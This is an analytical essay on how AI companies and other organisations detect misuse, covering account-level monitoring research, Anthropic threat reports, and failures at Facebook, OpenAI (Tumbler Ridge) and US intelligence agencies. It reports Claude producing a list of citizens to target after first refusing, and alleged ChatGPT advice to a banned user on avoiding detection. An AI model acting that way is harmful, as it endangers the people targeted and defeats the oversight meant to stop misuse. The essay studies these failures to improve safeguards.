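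In a Chinese case, GTG-14021, Claude first refused to produce a report for suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced one that named 10 private citizens to target. In a related case, it complied over many sessions without intervention. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly". Combining categories would not necessarily have helped, because all of this activity was surveillance and a consistent surveillance safeguard might have been enough.

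Detectors can also lag behind the rules. Anthropic's usage policy already prohibited weapons development when the six actors in its weapons section broke it. Anthropic says it "recently launched" new classifiers to better detect work on weapons and high-yield explosives, but it does not say when, or how good its earlier detection was. Investigators looking for weapons work found all four actors who were designing weapons systems, so the company was not relying on classifiers alone. But anyone comparing its published rules with the actors' conduct would have found no gap, even though the detectors needed strengthening.

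Even a well-designed weapons classifier might have missed the Russian procurement manager in GTG-27006. Anthropic describes each of the manager's requests, such as asking for quotes and looking up suppliers, as mundane on its own. Anthropic's biology classifier reliably blocked the most dangerous virus research but let two toxin projects through largely unimpeded, because it was deliberately limited to keeping known catastrophic weapons from novices. Anthropic concluded that it cannot rely on classifiers alone for this kind of research and also needs information about the account and the institution behind it.

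Combining scores doesn't fix a weak detector. If one of the four detectors in the invented example can't recognise the hybrid's conduct at all, the summed score catches the hybrid 20 percent of the time instead of 46. Detectors outside Anthropic are uneven too. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a test of publicly available safety classifiers, found that their performance varied substantially between categories of risk. Their precision (the share of their flags that were correct) was also much higher than their recall (the share of harmful content they flagged).

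### Monitoring accounts instead of messages

Outsiders know little about how well the companies' own monitors work. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) reported that no public evaluation of them existed. Researchers have therefore built their own monitors to test whether judging a whole account works better than judging one message or session at a time.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a model judge them together. They measured the chance that the detector would rank a random harmful case above a random harmless one, which is 50 percent for guessing. The larger of two models scored 71 percent when it judged prompts one at a time and 86 percent when it judged them together. A smaller model trained for the task improved only from 76 to 79 percent. A larger share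 of the flags were wrong when harmful prompts made up a small part of a user's traffic.

In *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026), experts list the components that each kind of attack requires. A model then checks the AI's answers in every session and records which components the user has obtained. Components stay on the record however many harmless sessions follow, and the system flags a user who has collected enough components of any one attack. In a test on 336 scenarios, this method caught 75.0 percent of attacks, while judging each session alone caught 44.6 percent.

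Isak and Dressman argue against giving each user a single harm score, because ordinary use would dilute the few sessions that matter. The fraudster evades a summed score for the same reason. Their alternative finds only attacks that experts have already broken down into parts, and Isak and Dressman generated only two kinds of attack.

Giving a model everything to read doesn't solve the problem either. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared three ways of presenting the same material to the same model. One set of scenarios had attacks visible within single sessions. In the other, Azarafrooz disguised many of the sessions to look harmless on their own. The harmless scenarios in the last column resembled attacks.

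| What the model read | Visible attacks caught (of 26) | Disguised attacks caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 | 14 | 9 |
| Every message from all sessions | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| The 50 most suspicious messages | 25 | 19 | 3 |

The numbers are small, so a difference of one or two attacks could easily be chance. Still, the model did no better with the full record than with single sessions, even though the full record was short enough for it to read. It did best when given messages already selected as worth reading.

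*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of corporate security, also recommends selecting first, using fixed rules to combine signals about the same identity before a language model sees them. It advises limiting what the model can then dismiss. When the model was used to filter out false alarms, it dismissed a third of the real attacks it was shown.

These studies support combining a user's sessions more strongly than they support combining harm categories. Isak and Dressman's system counts the components of each attack separately, so someone with half of what a phishing attack needs and half of what a bomb needs might never reach either threshold. Each of Azarafrooz's scenarios contains one attack. None of the studies compares hybrids with specialists, so they can't confirm or refute the break-even shares.

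Their false-alarm rates are also too high for a company with millions of users. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out that misuse is common in benchmarks but rare in reality, so they recommend reporting how much misuse a monitor catches at a fixed false-alarm rate. They set that rate at 10 percent of harmless conversations, a hundred times the allowance in the invented example. If half of Isak and Dressman's scenarios were attacks, their results imply that the system wrongly flagged about 3.6 percent of harmless users, or about 36,000 in a million. A company could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but it would then catch fewer than 75 percent of attacks, and the published results don't show how many fewer.

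Monitoring accounts also requires keeping records on every user, which reduces their privacy. It works only if the company knows which sessions belong to the same person. Isak and Dressman assumed that each attacker used one account, but a fake-news operator in Bangladesh (GTG-54006) rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Linking such accounts can bring back the dilution problem. For instance, a score averaged over the Russian drone developers' nine accounts could have hidden the only one used for weapons.

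## Three moderation failures and whether categories caused them

Case histories might show whether a category boundary has ever stopped a company from acting, which the experiments on account monitoring can't show. Three well-documented failures are Facebook's response to the "Stop the Steal" movement after the 2020 US election, the persistence of 764 (an online network that preys on children), and OpenAI's handling of a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

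The same questions apply to each failure: who knew what, whether a boundary between categories stopped them from acting on it, and whether a lower threshold or better account linking would have been enough. If a simpler remedy would have worked, the company didn't need to redraw its misuse taxonomy.

These cases are well known because they ended badly, so the warning signs look clearer now than they did at the time. They also don't show how often companies saw similar signs and no harm followed.

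### Facebook and "Stop the Steal"

In 2020 one of Facebook's main tools against organised manipulation was its rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which banned accounts from working together while hiding who was behind them. Investigators enforcing it look at actors and how they behave, much as Nimmo and Hutchins recommend. But the rule covers only people who deceive others about who they are.

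Most people in Stop the Steal used their real names. Kylie Jane Kremer, a pro-Trump activist, started the original Facebook group on election night, 3 November 2020, to promote the false claim that Donald Trump had won. According to BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20*, the group gained more than 300,000 members in 24 hours, and more than a million others were waiting to join. Facebook staff noticed it early because its comments contained so much hate and incitement to violence. The company removed it on 5 November, but other groups took its place. On 8 January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the US Capitol, reporters still found 66 active Stop the Steal groups.

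An internal Facebook task force studied what had gone wrong and posted its findings on the company's message board in March 2021. BuzzFeed News published the full text in April. The report is unusually good evidence about blind spots because the company's own analysts describe how its rules and enforcement worked together.

Facebook already had much of the relevant information and was doing some of what advocates of combined detection recommend. Its staff had software that added up signals across an entire group, including hate speech, incitement and references to banned organisations. Nearly 43 percent of Stop the Steal groups had at least five pieces of content that Facebook deemed violence and incitement, compared with 0.89 percent of all civic groups.

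Its staff had more trouble acting on what they saw. They could remove a group or page only when it crossed a violation threshold by itself, and most individual posts and comments broke no rule. They also treated Stop the Steal and "Storm the Capitol", the slogan for a later wave of events, differently when designating movements as harmful. As a result, the task force wrote, "we couldn't count strikes", the recorded violations that lead to heavier penalties. For example, if a company penalises a group after three strikes, a group with two strikes under each of two designations might escape the penalty. The task force also blamed "seams between policy areas" for forcing staff to deal with the movement piecemeal.

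There was also no settled rule against the movement's central harm, its effort to delegitimise an election, which the task force called "new territory" for both analysts and policymakers. The company had "little policy around coordinated authentic harm", and its rule on inauthentic behaviour was little help against most of the groups' administrators.

Category boundaries contributed to this failure. Some of the conduct fitted no category, and some stayed below the threshold because staff couldn't combine violations. But one of the most important boundaries came from a Facebook rule about actors, and it separated real accounts from fake ones rather than one type of harm from another. An AI company that reorganised its enforcement around actors could make the same mistake if, for example, its investigators covered only foreign governments and professional criminals.

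### Whether simpler remedies would have stopped the movement

A lower threshold would have helped. If Facebook had sent every group with five pieces of inciting content to a reviewer, it would have picked out Stop the Steal groups almost 50 times as often as ordinary civic groups, but more than half of the Stop the Steal groups would still have escaped review. The comparison also exaggerates how well the test would work, because it doesn't adjust for group size. Some Stop the Steal groups were enormous, and a large, mostly peaceful group can quickly accumulate five inciting posts.

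Linking accounts better would also have helped, and Facebook could have done it without unmasking anyone. In the largest Stop the Steal group, 137 people had each invited more than 500 others, and 88 of those 137 were administrators of other Stop the Steal groups. Across the movement, 0.3 percent of inviters sent 30 percent of the invitations. Facebook limited people to 100 invitations a day, but someone could still invite 500 people in five days.

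Removing these organisers would have slowed the movement without ending it. About a third of members joined without an invitation, and 82 percent of inviters had invited fewer than ten people. The task force struggled to show that hundreds of groups were coordinating, because ordinary users had adopted the slogan themselves. Investigators had no single actor to find, which is a problem for actor-level review as well as for harm categories.

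Facebook's response to the Patriot Party, a related movement to create a new party for Trump, is a partial comparison. This time, analysts compared the movement's network with those of Stop the Steal, militias and hate groups that other teams were tracking. The task force wrote that the Patriot Party's harm "might have been less apparent alone". When Facebook closed groups and their members joined others in large numbers, it restricted those groups too. The Patriot Party never grew as large as Stop the Steal, and the task force gave these measures much of the credit.

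The Patriot Party might have stayed smaller anyway, because it competed with Stop the Steal for supporters and lacked its celebrities. Only 1.1 percent of the members of Stop the Steal groups that Facebook acted against joined a Patriot Party group that it also acted against. Facebook had also introduced emergency restrictions during the crisis, so it is hard to separate the effect of comparing networks from that of being stricter.

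The original failure has other possible explanations. Facebook's analysts wrote that they could not easily tell at first whether they were seeing a coordinated campaign or legitimate speech by frightened and confused people. Joan Donovan, then research director of Harvard's Shorenstein Center, told BuzzFeed News that the movement had been visible for months and asked whether Facebook cared enough about democracy to act. If Donovan is right, Facebook could have done too little even with perfect categories.

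Facebook said the document was "not a definitive report" and came from one of many teams studying what had happened. The task force was also developing tools for analysing networks and ended the document by inviting colleagues to use them, so it had some reason to emphasise failures that its tools could fix. I still find its account of the strikes convincing, because it describes a specific obstacle for enforcement staff that the task force had little reason to invent.

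### The rule on coordinated social harm

In September 2021, Facebook announced a way to act against real people who cause harm together. In *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks*, Gleicher (2021), Facebook's head of security policy, described "coordinated social harm" as campaigns by networks of mainly authentic users who organise to break Facebook's rules systematically and cause harm on or off the platform. Gleicher argued that such a network could do far more harm than any single post or account.

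Facebook first used the approach against people associated with Querdenken, a German movement opposed to COVID-19 restrictions. They had broken rules on health misinformation, incitement, bullying, harassment and hate speech, and Facebook had repeatedly acted against their posts. This time it removed a network of accounts, pages and groups and blocked links to their websites, but it did not ban all Querdenken content.

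Gleicher told Nordot that some groups posed a significant risk and broke Facebook's rules but "don't necessarily rise to the level" for enforcement under its existing policies. This is close to a blind spot where conduct stays below every threshold. According to Inquirer's *Facebook to shut down harmful real networks on its platform*, Facebook's new approach, still in its early stages, would let security teams identify the core of a movement and take more sweeping action than removing posts or individual accounts.

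Facebook kept its separate rules on hate speech, incitement and misinformation but added a way to consider violations of them together. An AI company could similarly let an investigator consider a fraud violation and a surveillance violation together when deciding on a penalty, while specialists continued to judge each one.

The policy would probably have helped against the Stop the Steal groups that were full of hate and incitement. It would have been less useful against groups that mostly repeated false claims about the election, because Gleicher's definition still requires members to break existing rules. The policy also makes deciding who belongs to a network more important. A person who only shares a movement's opinions could lose their account because other members made threats, so Facebook's decision to target the core of the network was a significant safeguard.

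### The 764 network

The 764 network is a much clearer example of people who combine several kinds of harm. Its members look for vulnerable children, obtain compromising material and use it to force them into increasingly extreme acts, including self-harm. Some also plan violence against strangers. In *Violently Fixated Individuals*, Hadley, the executive director of Tech Against Terrorism, dates the network to 2021 and describes hundreds of chat groups on Discord and Telegram, with members in at least eight countries.

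By late 2025, according to Hadley, the FBI had opened more than 250 investigations related to 764 and placed it in the highest tier of terrorist threats. The bureau estimated that the network had exploited thousands of children. Discord had removed 34,000 associated accounts in one year. The number of members behind them may have been smaller, because one person can open many accounts, and people do so more often when a company keeps banning them.

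Authorities have treated the network as both child exploitation and terrorism. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged alleged leaders with running an international child exploitation enterprise with at least eight victims, some as young as 13. In October they charged an alleged leader in Arizona with terrorism offences, the first such charges against a 764 member. They accused him of conspiring to support terrorists by coercing people abroad to harm themselves and attempt suicide. In Britain, counterterrorism police investigated a man who had encouraged a woman to livestream her suicide and whose Telegram messages contained plans to kill a homeless person for status in the network. A court sentenced him to six years in January 2025.

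The distinction between child abuse and terrorism did not prevent prosecution in these cases, but it may have caused delays if police spent months deciding which unit should take a case. The cases also don't show how Discord or Telegram divided responsibility. Discord's 34,000 removals could be the work of one team that understood the whole network or of several that each saw part of it.

Hadley thinks existing moderation systems are poorly equipped for people who mix personal grievances, nihilism and the imagery of several extremist movements, because such people "defy traditional threat categories". Child protection and counterterrorism specialists have raised similar concerns at their joint events. But Hadley gives no example of a platform's child safety team banning a 764 member whom its counterterrorism team would have handled differently. Hadley puts more of the blame on platforms that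 fail to detect harmful material or whose algorithms recommend it to vulnerable users.

Hadley's best evidence of a harmful boundary is that Tech Against Terrorism has no established way to get help for a person who seems to be in crisis, even though platforms remove 80 to 90 percent of the material it flags through its reporting system. CSAM, by contrast, already has a reporting system. So two analysts could find the same coerced child, one through an abuse image and the other through a violent post, and only the first might have anywhere to send the case.

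That is a blind spot, but merging a platform's teams would not be enough to fix it. The second analyst also needs legal permission to share the child's information and a service that will accept the case. These services are usually local, while the child, the platform and the person giving the orders may be in three different countries. Hadley also describes platforms as removing material and doing nothing else, which is too sweeping for chatbots, since OpenAI already directs some distressed users to helplines.

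The network raises another difficulty for both ways of organising enforcement. The FBI has warned that many perpetrators are minors whom other members victimised first. A fifteen-year-old who threatens another child may be acting under threat. A child safety analyst might see a victim where a counterterrorism analyst sees a suspect, and both could be right. Reviewing the whole account would help them see this, provided they did not start by assuming that its owner was only a perpetrator.

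Hadley's own solution includes a new category, "violently fixated individuals", for people preoccupied with violence against others or themselves. It covers members of the online network 764, followers of violent misogynist ideologies, members of online communities that glorify mass killers, and people with no clear ideology. The category could catch people whom terrorism specialists turn away. Hadley gives the example of the man who killed three children in Southport, England, in 2024. Britain's counter-radicalisation programme had received three referrals about him but declined to take him on because it found no terrorist ideology. But a group this varied would need several kinds of expertise, so a company that created the category would still have to decide which specialists reviewed each case.

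Better account linking would probably do more against 764. Members persist by renaming their groups, returning after bans and moving between platforms. Discord could recognise more of its returning users, but it cannot see what they do on Telegram unless someone reports it. A lower threshold might help Discord catch a recruiter sooner, but it could also catch children who are talking about self-harm because they need support.

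### Tumbler Ridge: what OpenAI knew

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. Eleven days later, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

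OpenAI gave its fullest official explanation in a letter of 26 February to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered both a ban and a referral. They banned it for breaking the usage policy but did not refer it because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", the company's standard for referral at the time.

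The account therefore met the thresholds for review and a ban, but not for referral. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), one lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's systems had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". If that is accurate, the classifier identified the right kind of harm, but reviewers still had to decide whether the planning was serious enough to report.

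The attacker also used a second account. OpenAI's system for detecting people who return after a ban did not catch her. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

OpenAI had begun consulting mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts about its criteria "several months" before O'Leary's letter, and had already adopted the more flexible referral test it uses now. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account under the new protocol. The company promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of repeat offenders and periodic checks of its automated thresholds for violence.

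These changes mostly address thresholds and account linking. Bringing mental health experts into difficult decisions about violence does add expertise from another field, but nothing in the letter suggests that one harm team had information another team needed. However, the letter is OpenAI's own account of its failure, and a company facing public anger might prefer to discuss criteria it has already changed.

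If the new criteria were in use before the attack, OpenAI might also have caught its mistake by applying them to accounts it had recently banned for violence. O'Leary does not say when each change took effect. Rechecking old cases would not have required monitoring anyone new, but OpenAI would have had to keep the records.

### What the lawsuits allege

Victims' families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California, and by 2 September another 30 plaintiffs, including teachers and students, were filing their own (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). British Columbia sued on 21 September. The province complained that the company would not give it the shooter's chat logs (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

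Better detection might not have fixed the failure the plaintiffs describe. They allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team urged the company to report the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but the company refused. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* says the province makes the same allegation against the company's leadership. An amended complaint filed on 8 December says OpenAI rejected the recommendation twice, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

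If that is true, the right people recognised the danger and someone with more authority overruled them. ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs describe the team as a specialised unit of threat-assessment and counterterrorism professionals. Supporters of actor-level review would want investigators like these on the case. The plaintiffs say OpenAI's leaders were protecting the company from liability and a lower valuation. OpenAI denies this and says its chief executive, Sam Altman, was not involved in the decision. Altman did publicly apologise in April for the company's failure to alert the police.

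The plaintiffs also allege that the attacker used her second account to tell ChatGPT that OpenAI had closed her previous one over violent content. They say ChatGPT then advised her on avoiding detection and continued to discuss mass murder with her for months. When a user says that a company has already banned them for violence, that is a very clear clue for linking their accounts. OpenAI could have searched for such statements without combining scores from different harm categories. Some of the people it found would have been joking or complaining about an unfair ban, but a reviewer could have compared each account with the company's records.

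Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that it did not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn. OpenAI says ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 of the attacker's prompts and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It also says her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90 percent after she wrote that she disliked its newer safeguards and would use another AI model.

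The refusals may show that ChatGPT's safeguards often worked, but they also show that the model repeatedly detected requests it should not fulfil. A company could send an account to a reviewer after a certain number of refusals, even if no single request looked like an imminent threat. How useful that would have been here depends on how many refusals came from the second account and what they concerned. If most were about violence, a count within that one category would have been enough.

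### Whether the threshold or the categories failed

On the public record, OpenAI's failures in the Tumbler Ridge case were in its reporting threshold and its linking of accounts, both within a single harm category. Its violence detector found the first account, and its reviewers banned it for violence. They could have reported it without information from a fraud or cyber team. If OpenAI had linked the second account to the first, it could have banned that one for violence too.

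A referral might not have prevented the attack. The ban came eight months before it, and nobody knows what the RCMP would have found or been able to do. US prosecutors have charged a Washington state woman with conspiracy in the attack. They say she chatted with the attacker for months, gave advice and agreed not to call the police. If so, some of the best evidence was in conversations that OpenAI could not have seen, however it organised its staff.

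Lowering the threshold would also lead companies to report more people who never attack anyone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company bans 5,000 accounts a year for violent content and one of their owners later attacks someone. If the company reported every account it banned, the police would get that person's name along with 4,999 others. This is why a company might require more evidence for a referral than for a ban. OpenAI is trying to find a point in between with its new criteria. To judge whether it has succeeded, an outsider would need to know how many accounts the criteria flag and how many of those the police consider serious.

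Evidence in the lawsuits could still change the one-category reading. On 3 December, US District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the public release of most of the disputed material about the attacker's chats. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Corley said the attacker had identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor struggling with her mental health. Corley also noted the allegation that ChatGPT had responded to the attacker's requests for violent sexualised fantasies. She allowed the parties to redact specific guidance on making explosives or other weapons.

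The conversations may therefore have concerned child safety, mental health and weapons as well as violence. A child safety specialist might have seen a teenager who needed help, while a violence specialist was deciding whether she was dangerous. As with 764, when a company divides the work by harm, different teams can see the same person in different roles. Someone who considered everything together might have found the violent conversations more urgent because of her age and mental health.

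A moderation failure can involve an account that covers several subjects without being caused by a category boundary. OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to look beyond the flagged exchange, and its child safety team is in the same department as the investigators who allegedly recommended the referral. The important evidence would be internal records of what each reviewer saw and could do about it.

| What the records might show | What it would mean |
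|---|---|
| Investigators read the relevant conversations and managers rejected a referral | A failure of judgement, or a referral threshold that was too high |
| A child safety or self-harm detector flagged the account, but the people deciding on the referral never learned of it | A blind spot, if the missing information would probably have changed their decision |
| Reviewers read only the conversations about guns, and the rest held stronger evidence of an attack | A review that was too narrow, and a blind spot if they stopped because the rest belonged to another team |
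| Other teams flagged the second account but could not see the earlier ban for violence | A blind spot as well as a failure of account linking |
| No detector flagged the second account, although it contained obvious threats | A failure of detection within the category of violence |

More than one of these could be true, because OpenAI made separate decisions about the two accounts. The released conversations can show what the attacker wrote, but the plaintiffs would need OpenAI's review logs and internal messages to show who read it. The court plans to hear OpenAI's motion to dismiss on 11 February 2027. If the lawsuits go ahead, the logs and messages may become public.

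## What intelligence failures show about divided organisations

The public still doesn't know who at OpenAI read what before the Tumbler Ridge attack, but official investigators of intelligence failures have been able to read agencies' internal messages and question their staff. Their findings show in detail how one part of an organisation can hold a warning that another part needs. They also contain evidence that joining the parts together isn't enough.

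### How a division of labour hides information

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this problem structural secrecy. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on a cold morning in January 1986. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made its booster rockets, had warned that low temperatures might stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. The shuttle disintegrated 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board. Vaughan concluded that the launch decision was a mistake, although she told Columbia Magazine that it had first looked like "a typical case of misconduct" (*How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*).

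Structural secrecy can occur without anyone concealing anything. Specialists learn different things, record them in different places and pass on shortened versions. A manager who reads a summary doesn't know what the writer left out, and so has no reason to ask for it. Similarly, if a fraud analyst closes a case as "romance scam, banned", a colleague who reads only that label won't learn that the scammer also planned to blackmail a child.

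Besides structural secrecy, Vaughan's explanation includes the "normalization of deviance", according to Psych Safety's summary of the book. Each time the seals eroded more than their design allowed and the shuttle returned safely, NASA came to see the damage as more acceptable. Better communication does little when everyone has learned to see a warning sign as normal. The managers who approved the launch had also heard the engineers' objections, so the final decision was a failure of judgement as well as of information.

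Amy Zegart, a political scientist, puts more weight on the age of an organisation's divisions. In *September 11 and the Adaptation Failure of U.S. Intelligence Agencies*, she argues that the CIA and FBI failed to adapt to terrorism after the Cold War, even though policymakers knew about the threat and the need for change. In *Spying Blind*, she blames resistance inside the agencies, the interests of politicians and officials, and the fragmented structure of the federal government. She counts 23 missed opportunities to disrupt the September 11 plot. Erik Dahl praises the book in his review but notes that not all experts accept organisation as the main cause.

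If Vaughan is right that any division of labour hides information, redrawing a company's misuse categories will only change which actors it misses. If the trouble instead comes from categories that suited an earlier threat, as Zegart argues, the company could do much better by revising them as misusers change. The history of September 11 contains evidence for both explanations.

### What the CIA and FBI knew about two hijackers

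Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. The CIA had known about Mihdhar for 20 months. The table follows *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report that gives several officials false first names. The details about Mihdhar's passport come from Zegart.

| Date | What officials learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | The CIA watched Mihdhar at an al-Qaeda meeting in Malaysia and learned his full name, his passport number and that he had a US visa | It lost his trail in Bangkok and did not put him on the State Department's watchlist |
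| March 2000 | A cable told the CIA's Bin Ladin unit that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles | Several people opened it, but nobody acted |
| January 2001 | An informant recognised "Khallad", who had helped direct the bombing of the warship USS Cole, in a photograph from the Malaysia meeting | The CIA neither resumed its search for Mihdhar nor told the FBI's Cole investigators |
| May 2001 | "John", a CIA official on loan to the FBI, reread the cables about the visa and the flight | He concentrated on Malaysia and didn't check whether either man was in the United States |
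| June 2001 | CIA and FBI staff discussed photographs from the meeting | The FBI's investigators left without learning about the visa |
| August 2001 | "Mary", an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA, found the cables, and immigration officials told her that Mihdhar had entered the country on 4 July | Both men went on the watchlist, and the FBI gave one agent the job of finding Mihdhar |

The June meeting in New York is a good example of structural secrecy. "Jane", an FBI analyst, showed surveillance photographs to agents investigating the Cole bombing. They asked why the pictures had been taken and where the rest were. Jane had found reports that connected Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East, but they carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without permission. "Dave", a CIA analyst, knew about Mihdhar's visa, Hazmi's flight and the identification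 of Khallad. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he believed he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Jane assumed he would speak up if he knew the answers. Mihdhar received a new visa two days after the meeting.

The restriction on Jane's reports was part of what officials called "the wall". American law set different rules for FBI surveillance in intelligence and criminal cases, and the Justice Department didn't want prosecutors using intelligence powers to get around the criminal rules. In 1995 it issued procedures to control contact between the two sides. Many officials came to believe that the procedures prohibited far more than they did.

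That belief did the most harm in late August. One of the Cole investigators read Jane's request to find Mihdhar and wanted to help, but she told him that he couldn't because he worked on criminal cases, and that he had to destroy his copy of the request. He replied angrily that "someday someone will die". According to the 9/11 Commission, he could have searched for Mihdhar under the existing Cole case, and the National Security Agency had already approved passing its information to him. The search went instead to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and Jane had marked it "routine", which gave him 30 days.

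A boundary between teams can do harm even when the written rules allow people to share information across it. An AI company could have the same problem with CSAM. The law restricts who may see the images, and a cautious child safety analyst might wrongly conclude that it also forbids warning the fraud team about the account involved.

### "Zone defense" and "man-to-man"

John used sports terms to explain how the agencies differed. The CIA played a "zone defense", in which each officer covered an area, and John's was Southeast Asia. The FBI played "man-to-man", with an agent following a case from beginning to end. When the CIA lost track of Mihdhar in 2000, its desk officer moved on to other work, and by the time the cable about Hazmi arrived, following it up was no longer that officer's job.

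Organising investigations around actors instead of harm categories can still fail if nobody has the job of analysing new information about each actor. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the main planner of the September 11 attacks, already faced criminal charges over an earlier plot, and the CIA made him the responsibility of a branch that tracked down fugitives and had no analytical role. In June 2001 a source reported that he was recruiting people to travel to the United States and carry out attacks. In August another cable gave his nickname, Mukhtar, which had appeared in reports about a suspected plotter that spring. Nobody connected these reports, because no unit was responsible for working out what new information about him meant. An AI company could repeat the mistake if it gave each actor who spans several categories to an investigator whose only task was to find and ban accounts.

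The September 11 plot fell into what the 9/11 Commission called "the void between the foreign and domestic threats". Agencies that worked abroad looked for attacks on Americans abroad, while domestic agencies waited for signs of al-Qaeda members already settled in the United States. Neither group was looking for foreigners who would come from abroad to attack targets inside the country, as the hijackers did.

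In another case, the relevant people discussed the evidence but had difficulty fitting it into a legal category. In August immigration officials arrested Zacarias Moussaoui for overstaying his visa. He had little knowledge of flying but wanted to practise taking off and landing a Boeing 747. FBI agents in Minneapolis suspected a hijacking and wanted to search his laptop. To get an intelligence warrant, they had to show that he was probably an agent of a foreign power. French officials linked him to a rebel leader in Chechnya, and the FBI and CIA then argued over whether the Chechen rebels counted as one. FBI headquarters decided that the link didn't meet the requirement.

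The Commission thought a larger and different effort might have found Mihdhar and Hazmi, who had used their real names. The government could then have detained them, which might have derailed the attacks. But even if investigators had started on 23 August, they would have needed luck as well as skill to find the two men in time.

### The centre that was supposed to connect the dots

In 2004 the US government created the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) to bring together intelligence on terrorism from across its agencies. The centre missed Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian who tried to blow up a plane approaching Detroit on Christmas Day 2009. His bomb failed to explode properly, and passengers and crew overpowered him.

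The government had received an unusually good warning in November, when Abdulmutallab's father told officials at the US embassy in Nigeria that he feared his son had fallen in with extremists in Yemen. The NCTC added Abdulmutallab to its main database of people with suspected links to terrorism, but not to the shorter list that would have kept him off the plane.

In its 2010 report *Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253*, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence listed 14 failures. Some resembled the failures that preceded the September 11 attacks. The CIA did not send its reports to every part of the agency that needed them, and it did not pass on some key information until after the attack. FBI analysts could not open all the relevant reports.

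Other failures had little to do with barriers between agencies. Analysts at the CIA and the NCTC failed to connect reports that were available to them. The NCTC's watchlisting staff did not do the further research that might have justified putting Abdulmutallab on a watchlist. A limited name search at the CIA missed the most important reports. Analysts also focused on threats to Americans in Yemen instead of threats to the United States itself. The committee found that no agency considered itself responsible for tracking every terrorist threat, although Congress had created the NCTC largely for that purpose.

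The case clearly shows that giving people access to the same information is not enough if they lack good search tools or think that connecting it is someone else's job. It is weaker evidence that the centre was useless, because some barriers were still in place in 2009 and the public hears much more about the plots such a centre misses than about those it helps to stop.

Fusion centres have a poorer record. State and local governments set them up after 2001, with federal support, to combine information from police and other agencies. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reviewed 13 months of their reporting to the Department of Homeland Security in *Federal Support for and Involvement in State and Local Fusion Centers* (2012). The department never published 188 of the 610 draft reports from 2009 and 2010, often because they contained nothing useful or risked violating people's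 civil liberties. Only 94 of the 386 unclassified reports it published had any connection to terrorism, and more than a quarter of those 94 seemed to duplicate information that the FBI had already shared. The investigators found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to disrupt an active plot.

The department called the findings out of date and misleading, and supporters of the centres pointed out that they also helped police with ordinary crime. But that broader role may explain some of the disappointing results. Most of the reports concerned crimes such as drug smuggling, so terrorism analysts had to read many that were irrelevant to their work. An AI company could create the same problem for its investigators by sending them every weak signal from every harm category.

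### Southport and the question of ideology

In July 2024, a 17-year-old killed three girls at a children's dance class in Southport. Teachers had already referred him three times to Prevent, the British programme that tries to stop people being drawn into terrorism. Police officers assess each referral first and pass those they think suitable to Channel, where a panel from several agencies decides how to help the person. The police closed all three of his referrals without sending them to Channel. The Home Office's *Prevent Learning Review* reconstructs each decision from police records.

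A teacher made the first referral to Prevent in December 2019, when the boy was 13. His previous school had excluded him for carrying a knife. At his new school, he had searched for American school shootings and asked for a picture of a severed head. Six days after the referral, he returned to his old school with a knife and attacked a pupil with a hockey stick. Prevent officers visited him in January and recorded his explanation that he had followed a link from a news article. They closed the case that month, with no record that they had received his school search history or the results from his seized devices. They acknowledged that he was "extremely vulnerable", but saw no terrorism or extremism concerns and noted that other agencies were already supporting him.

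The second referral, in February 2021, concerned social media posts that mentioned Colonel Gaddafi. Someone had misspelled the boy's surname when creating the record, and the supervisor couldn't find the first referral. The third came in April, after a teacher saw that he had searched for a London bomb. His surname was misspelled again, in a different way. Officers knew about the earlier referrals but decided that he was simply interested in history and current affairs.

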